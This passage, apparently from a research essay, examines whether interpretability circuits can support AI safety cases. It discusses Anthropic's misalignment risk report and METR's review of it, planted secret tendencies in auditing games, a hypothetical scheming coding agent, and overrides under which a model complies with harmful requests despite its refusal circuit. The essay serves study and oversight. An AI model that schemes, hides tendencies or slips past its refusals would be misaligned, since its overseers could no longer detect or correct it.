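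Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" because of behaviour that people had observed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

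The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

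Researchers also have to make an argument from limited capabilities again for each new model. Anthropic's assessment covers its models as of July 2026, and the later Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more reasoning without writing it down. A good understanding of how a model chooses its actions might still apply after such an increase in capability, which is one reason people hoped for safety cases based on understanding. But the mechanisms can also change between models, so researchers would have to check them again.

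### Testing what decision-makers understand

A safety case can also fail because the person who approves it doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that this is becoming more likely as companies face pressure to move quickly and use AI to write documents that look coherent. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), they propose making the decision-maker's understanding part of the evidence.

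Under their proposal, a decision-maker would have to show an understanding of the decision, how it is framed, the system in the setting where people will use it, and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker would show that they can explain, reason about, make predictions from, challenge and revise each of these. They would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. If a safety case cites a circuit, that record would have to include the parts of the model that nobody has explained.

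Barrett and colleagues borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that isn't strictly true but is true enough for its purpose. Circuits fit this description well. The IOI circuit is true enough to explain how GPT-2 small usually picks the right name, but not to predict when it will pick the wrong one. The proposal would require a developer to say which simplifications an argument uses and justify each one for the decision in question. A circuit that was good enough to explain an incident would then need a new justification before anyone used it to support a claim about future behaviour.

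They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The danger is that the agent might be scheming. Working through the requirements led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone, so no one knows whether the tests would distinguish someone who understands a safety case from someone who has learned to repeat it.

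## What further evidence would close the gap?

A developer who relies on a circuit in a safety case needs evidence for each of the six premises that lead from finding a circuit to predicting the model's behaviour. Researchers can at least partly test each premise, but most tests cover only the inputs they try. Proofs can cover more inputs, though so far they work only on very small or specially built models.

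### Matching the model on every prompt

The easiest improvement is to report a circuit's error agreement and worst cases alongside its average score. This requires no new method, but it does require enough prompts on which the model errs. If a model errs on 1% of prompts, 10,000 prompts contain about 100 errors, and an error agreement of 50% on those would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

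Researchers can check a circuit on every prompt in a finite set. Somani (2026) did this in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* for a circuit that decides whether a quotation should close with a single or a double quotation mark. A solver, a program that either proves a statement or returns a counterexample, confirmed that the circuit chose the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts in the set. It also confirmed that small disturbances to the circuit's final activations never changed the choice.

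The proof compares the circuit with a correct reference program rather than with the original model, so it doesn't show that the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. The model was also very unusual, because Somani had taken a network the size of GPT-2 small, removed its normalisation, changed its attention and activation functions, and replaced some attention heads with short symbolic programs.

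Circuits from the usual kind of search had not passed. Over three rounds of testing on prompt sets fixed in advance, small circuits were nearly but not fully exact on new prompts. For the closely related task of choosing a closing bracket, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at scale "we must build the object we can verify".

Other proofs start from a single prompt and cover a small continuous region around it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to two of the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit, using 60 prompts. One head attended most to the expected token on all 60 prompts, and the other did so on 36. Within the smallest region tested, the researchers could prove that the first head's main target stayed the same for every prompt. They could prove this for the second head on only one prompt,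 so they could certify both heads together only on that prompt.

The method can fail to prove something true, so a missing proof is not a counterexample. The regions are also too small to contain any other sentence. By the paper's calibration, even regions two to four times wider reach only 3–7% of the way to the nearest change of token. These certificates show how a head responds to slight numerical disturbances, which are much smaller than the change made by rewording a prompt.

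### A circuit that survives changes to the examples

The case for a particular circuit gets stronger if researchers keep finding it on new prompts and with other search methods. The circuit should also matter more for its own task than circuits found for other tasks do. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for part of this, covering small changes to the set of examples used in the search.

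They delete each example at random with probability p, run an ordinary search algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it. If more than that share reject it, the method certifies that it is outside the circuit. When the runs disagree, the method makes no decision and leaves the component out. The number of changes to the example set that a certified decision can withstand is

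r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

For image models, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. The formula then gives 1.17, which rounds down to r = 1. With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one example would leave every certified decision unchanged. With larger example sets, they certified circuits against up to 59 changes.

In GPT-2 small, the method's certified IOI circuit also had 58% fewer connections than the one from ordinary EAP-IG, and both had perfect accuracy.

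But the guarantee is about the search and doesn't extend to the model. Another algorithm could return a different circuit that is just as stable, and a stable circuit can still be a poor copy. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers find hard, the full ResNet-101 model was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. As predictions of the model's answers, however, the circuits were wrong on at least 87% of the photographs. (Each circuit saw only pictures of its own class, so a bias towards that answer would also have helped it.)

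### Models with known answers

To measure how often a search misses part of a circuit, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. They assigned each step of a program to particular components. During training, they patched activations from one input into the network's run on another, and trained the network to change its output as the program would after the same swap.

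With an earlier version of this training, a network could pass even if unassigned components helped compute its output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. On 16 of the resulting models, some search methods clearly performed better than others. ACDC beat a method that selects whole components, EAP-IG was a strong competitor, and a simpler relative of EAP-IG did poorly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) calls benchmarks of this kind the clearest established source of known circuits.

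Even in InterpBench's models, the known circuit holds only for the task's own inputs. Training stops components outside the circuit from affecting the output on those inputs, but they could still affect it on others. InterpBench can measure how well a method recovers a circuit, but it can't show whether the method would detect a second pathway that the task's inputs never activate.

Auditing games apply the same idea to hidden behaviour in larger models. One team trains a model to have a secret tendency, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a deliberately misaligned model for a similar purpose, to test their written descriptions of activations.

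These games need many planted behaviours to give a useful estimate of the miss rate. If investigators find 18 of 20, the observed miss rate is 10%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 28%. A developer who used the 10% figure in a safety case would be relying on very little data.

### Looking for second routes and overrides

Researchers can search for a second route by repeating the method Gong and colleagues used to find backups, removing each new group of components until the behaviour stops. Each step needs random ablations as a control, and the result still covers only routes that the test prompts activate.

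With further training, a model can also find a new route to the same behaviour and stop depending on a mechanism, even one that researchers installed on purpose. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced attention heads with symbolic programs and then trained the model until it could do its tasks again. The retrained model no longer needed the programs. When Somani changed the training to make the programs matter, the mechanism shifted to another head later in the network.

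Evidence of an override comes from prompts on which the circuit is active but the behaviour doesn't occur. Researchers can record the circuit's activity on a large, varied collection of prompts and read the ones where that activity doesn't match the model's behaviour. They can also use an optimiser to rewrite prompts so that the circuit stays active while the unwanted reply becomes more likely. Once they have a few cases, they can trace what changed inside the model, as Goel and colleagues did for harm pressure.

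If such a search finds nothing, that result depends heavily on the search method. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that robustness to one method of searching for bad inputs generally transfers weakly to others. A team should therefore use several unrelated methods, including having people try to break the model by hand.

### Testing what the parts do

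Ordinary ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test a whole explanation, including the role it assigns to each part. Researchers write the explanation as a diagram, match its steps to parts of the model, and swap activations between inputs in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is correct.

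In the post's example, a small model receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D checks whether either test succeeded. The third number and component C are supposed to be irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input.

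The researchers make as many of these swaps as they can at once, working backwards from the output. If the model then does much worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. This test is likely to expose a false label, because swaps that would be harmless if the label were true destroy information the component carries. An explanation can also include an imperfect rule, which predicts particular mistakes the model should make.

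Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. It checks whether a component groups inputs as the explanation predicts, and two different explanations can predict the same groups. The test also draws every replacement from the chosen dataset, so the false explanation that h alone decides would pass in the toy refusal model.

To catch that mistake, researchers must test the model on new kinds of input, and they should write down their predictions first. Otherwise, they can easily decide afterwards that a failed case was never part of the claim. The most useful predictions are ones that would not follow from a vaguer theory, like the one about "@@" and line breaks.

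Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers should make interpretability claims falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so that interpretability could become a form of model evaluation. In one of their examples, a refusal feature that earlier researchers had extracted from chat-formatted text didn't carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

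Rewording a prompt is another simple test of a label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after rewordings designed as attacks. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the tool used to extract features. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the average overlap was between 0.13 and 0.54. In one case, features about workplace culture replaced features about growing a pathogen, so a safety reviewer who relied on the labels would have let the reworded request through.

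Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since one-word substitutions changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff also trained feature extractors to follow the model more closely when the text was reworded. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features in one GPT-2 layer would survive. Their proofs work on one layer at a time and don't yet extend to a full model.

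### Proofs that use the mechanism

A proof about the whole model avoids the question of whether a circuit accurately reproduces the model's behavior. But usually the only obvious way to construct such a proof is to run the model on every possible input, which is infeasible for a language model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding a mechanism should make a shorter proof possible.

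Some proofs about a model's accuracy combine a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from the model's weights, and the argument shows that, whatever the weights are, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. If the program is based on a wrong explanation of how the model works, the number may be far too low to be useful, but the true accuracy will still be at least that high.

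The test used 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks. Each model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each step up in size multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4. On the sequence (12, 40, 7, 25), the head attends mostly to 40, so the model outputs 40.

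| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | about 141 trillion |
| Separate the model's three paths | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the rest of the explanation too | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The middle proof treats the model as three paths: how much the head attends to each number, what it writes after attending, and what the last number contributes directly. Because the head outputs a weighted average, a mixture of wrong numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would alone. The program can therefore check simpler sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For (12, 40, 7, 25), these include (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25). If the model gets all of the simpler sequences right, it must also get the original right.

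The shortest proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so it can group many small numbers and assume the worst case among them. This saves more computation but loses a lot of accuracy.

Unexplained parts of the model weaken the bound. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points, and ten unexplained parts can each change that lead by up to 1 in either direction. If their effects are unrelated, they typically add up to about 3, and the answer stays the same. But a proof has to allow for all ten reducing the lead at once, so it can't guarantee the answer. Explaining why the effects cancel could restore the guarantee.

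Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each matrix behind the attention pattern separately. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, compact proofs will be hard to extend to deep networks, where errors can build up over many layers.

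Later work has extended the method, but not to language models of useful size. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had given two conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and neither yielded a useful bound on accuracy. With a new explanation, Wu and colleagues proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, three times faster than trying every input. The length and strength of a proof can therefore help researchers choose between explanations.

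Researchers had to write all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers at once. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the full model.

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, although the models actually made about 13,000 on average. A safety claim might depend on exactly the cases a model gets wrong. A proof also requires a precise definition of the inputs and the correct outputs, and nobody has written one for "harmful request".

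### What zero failures show

Random testing needs no such definition. Suppose a developer takes 3,000 independent requests of type X, runs the model on all of them, and sees it refuse every time. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a developer tests 3,000 prompts and finds no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on similar requests is at most about 0.1%. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.) A million similar requests could still include about 1,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million prompts without a failure. The limit would not apply to a different kind of request, such as the same question in multiple-choice form, however many prompts the developer tested.

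Finding a circuit doesn't change this calculation. The limit is the same whether or not anybody knows what produced the 3,000 refusals. To improve on it, researchers would need to know how the mechanism fails. For example, they might show that the model complies only when a particular override is active. If the override is active in 1 request in 1,000, and the model complies in 1 in 1,000 of those cases, the failure rate is

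1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Each of these rates is much easier to measure than a rate of one in a million. But the calculation works only if the researchers have identified the right override, there are no others, and they can find or generate enough realistic requests that activate it. To draw conclusions about a different kind of request, they would also have to show what the override does on requests of that kind.

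Wu and Hilton tested ways of estimating the probability of such rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Each rare output was a particular token appearing as the model's top prediction, with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

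Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs that favour the rare output, then gives each one a lower weight to correct for the oversampling. An input drawn 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth as much. The drawback is that the method must find at least one input that triggers the output.

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without needing to find an input that produces it. The better version splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false. Both approaches beat ordinary random sampling.

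Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of a rare output in stages, much like the calculation with the override. They keep the activations closest to producing the output, make varied copies of them, and repeat with a stricter threshold. They then multiply the shares that pass each stage to get the final estimate. This method usually did better than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer to overestimate.

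These methods are promising partly because they can use information from inside the model without fully explaining how it works. But Parulekar and Liu also worked with models of one to four layers, and both studies used artificial token strings and a single output token. A refusal takes many tokens, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real requests.

### A test plan for a refusal circuit

Before testing a circuit, a team should decide how it will use the result. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They ask how precisely a study specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works, including compared with simpler methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. A correct explanation can fail this standard if it doesn't change any decision.

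Suppose the claim is "this circuit makes the model refuse requests of type X", and a developer wants to use it to decide whether the model needs a separate filter. The claim implies that the circuit becomes active on these requests and that its activity causes the refusals. Every request then falls into one of four groups:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit active | Fits the claim, if ablation stops the refusal | An override, or a circuit too weak to decide the outcome |
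| Circuit inactive | A second route | The circuit failed to respond to the request |

Both cells on the right contradict the claim. The lower left cell contradicts it too, since something else made the model refuse, but it is less worrying if the developer only needs a refusal.

The team should begin by writing down what counts as type X, including the languages, formats and lengths of conversation it covers. It should also fix the model version, the circuit, the definition of a refusal, and how active the circuit must be to count as active. Then it can run these tests, with the pass marks chosen in advance:

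| Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Run the whole model on 3,000 fresh requests of type X | The model complies more often than the claim allows |
| Repeat the search with new prompts and another method | The new circuits predict different replies to the same requests |
| Compare the circuit and the model on wrongly accepted and wrongly refused requests | The circuit gets the right answer where the model doesn't |
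| Ablate the circuit, then ablate random parts and circuits for other tasks | Refusals continue, or the other ablations stop them just as often |
| Activate the circuit on harmless requests | The model answers as usual, or produces nonsense |
| Remove the circuit and look for components that take over | Another group of components restores the refusals |
| Search for requests on which the circuit is active and the model complies | The search finds cases that recur on repeated runs |
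| Predict replies to new formats and languages | The predictions are no better than those of a classifier that reads only the text |
| Measure the circuit on other refusals and on harmless requests about the same subject | The circuit is just as active there, so "type X" is the wrong label |

Some of these results are more damaging than others. If a backup takes over after an ablation, removing the circuit would not remove the refusals, but the circuit may still cause them in the intact model. If the text classifier predicts refusals as well as the circuit does, the circuit may still cause them, but knowing about it doesn't help the developer decide about the filter.

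The team should also search for overrides before it finalizes the wording of its claim. If, for example, the model refuses all 3,000 ordinary requests but complies with 40 of 500 multiple-choice versions, and the circuit is active in all 40, the original claim is false. The team could instead claim that the circuit makes this version of the model refuse openly worded requests of type X, but it would need fresh requests to test that narrower claim. It could also use the 40 examples to trace the override. It would have to repeat the tests after any further training.
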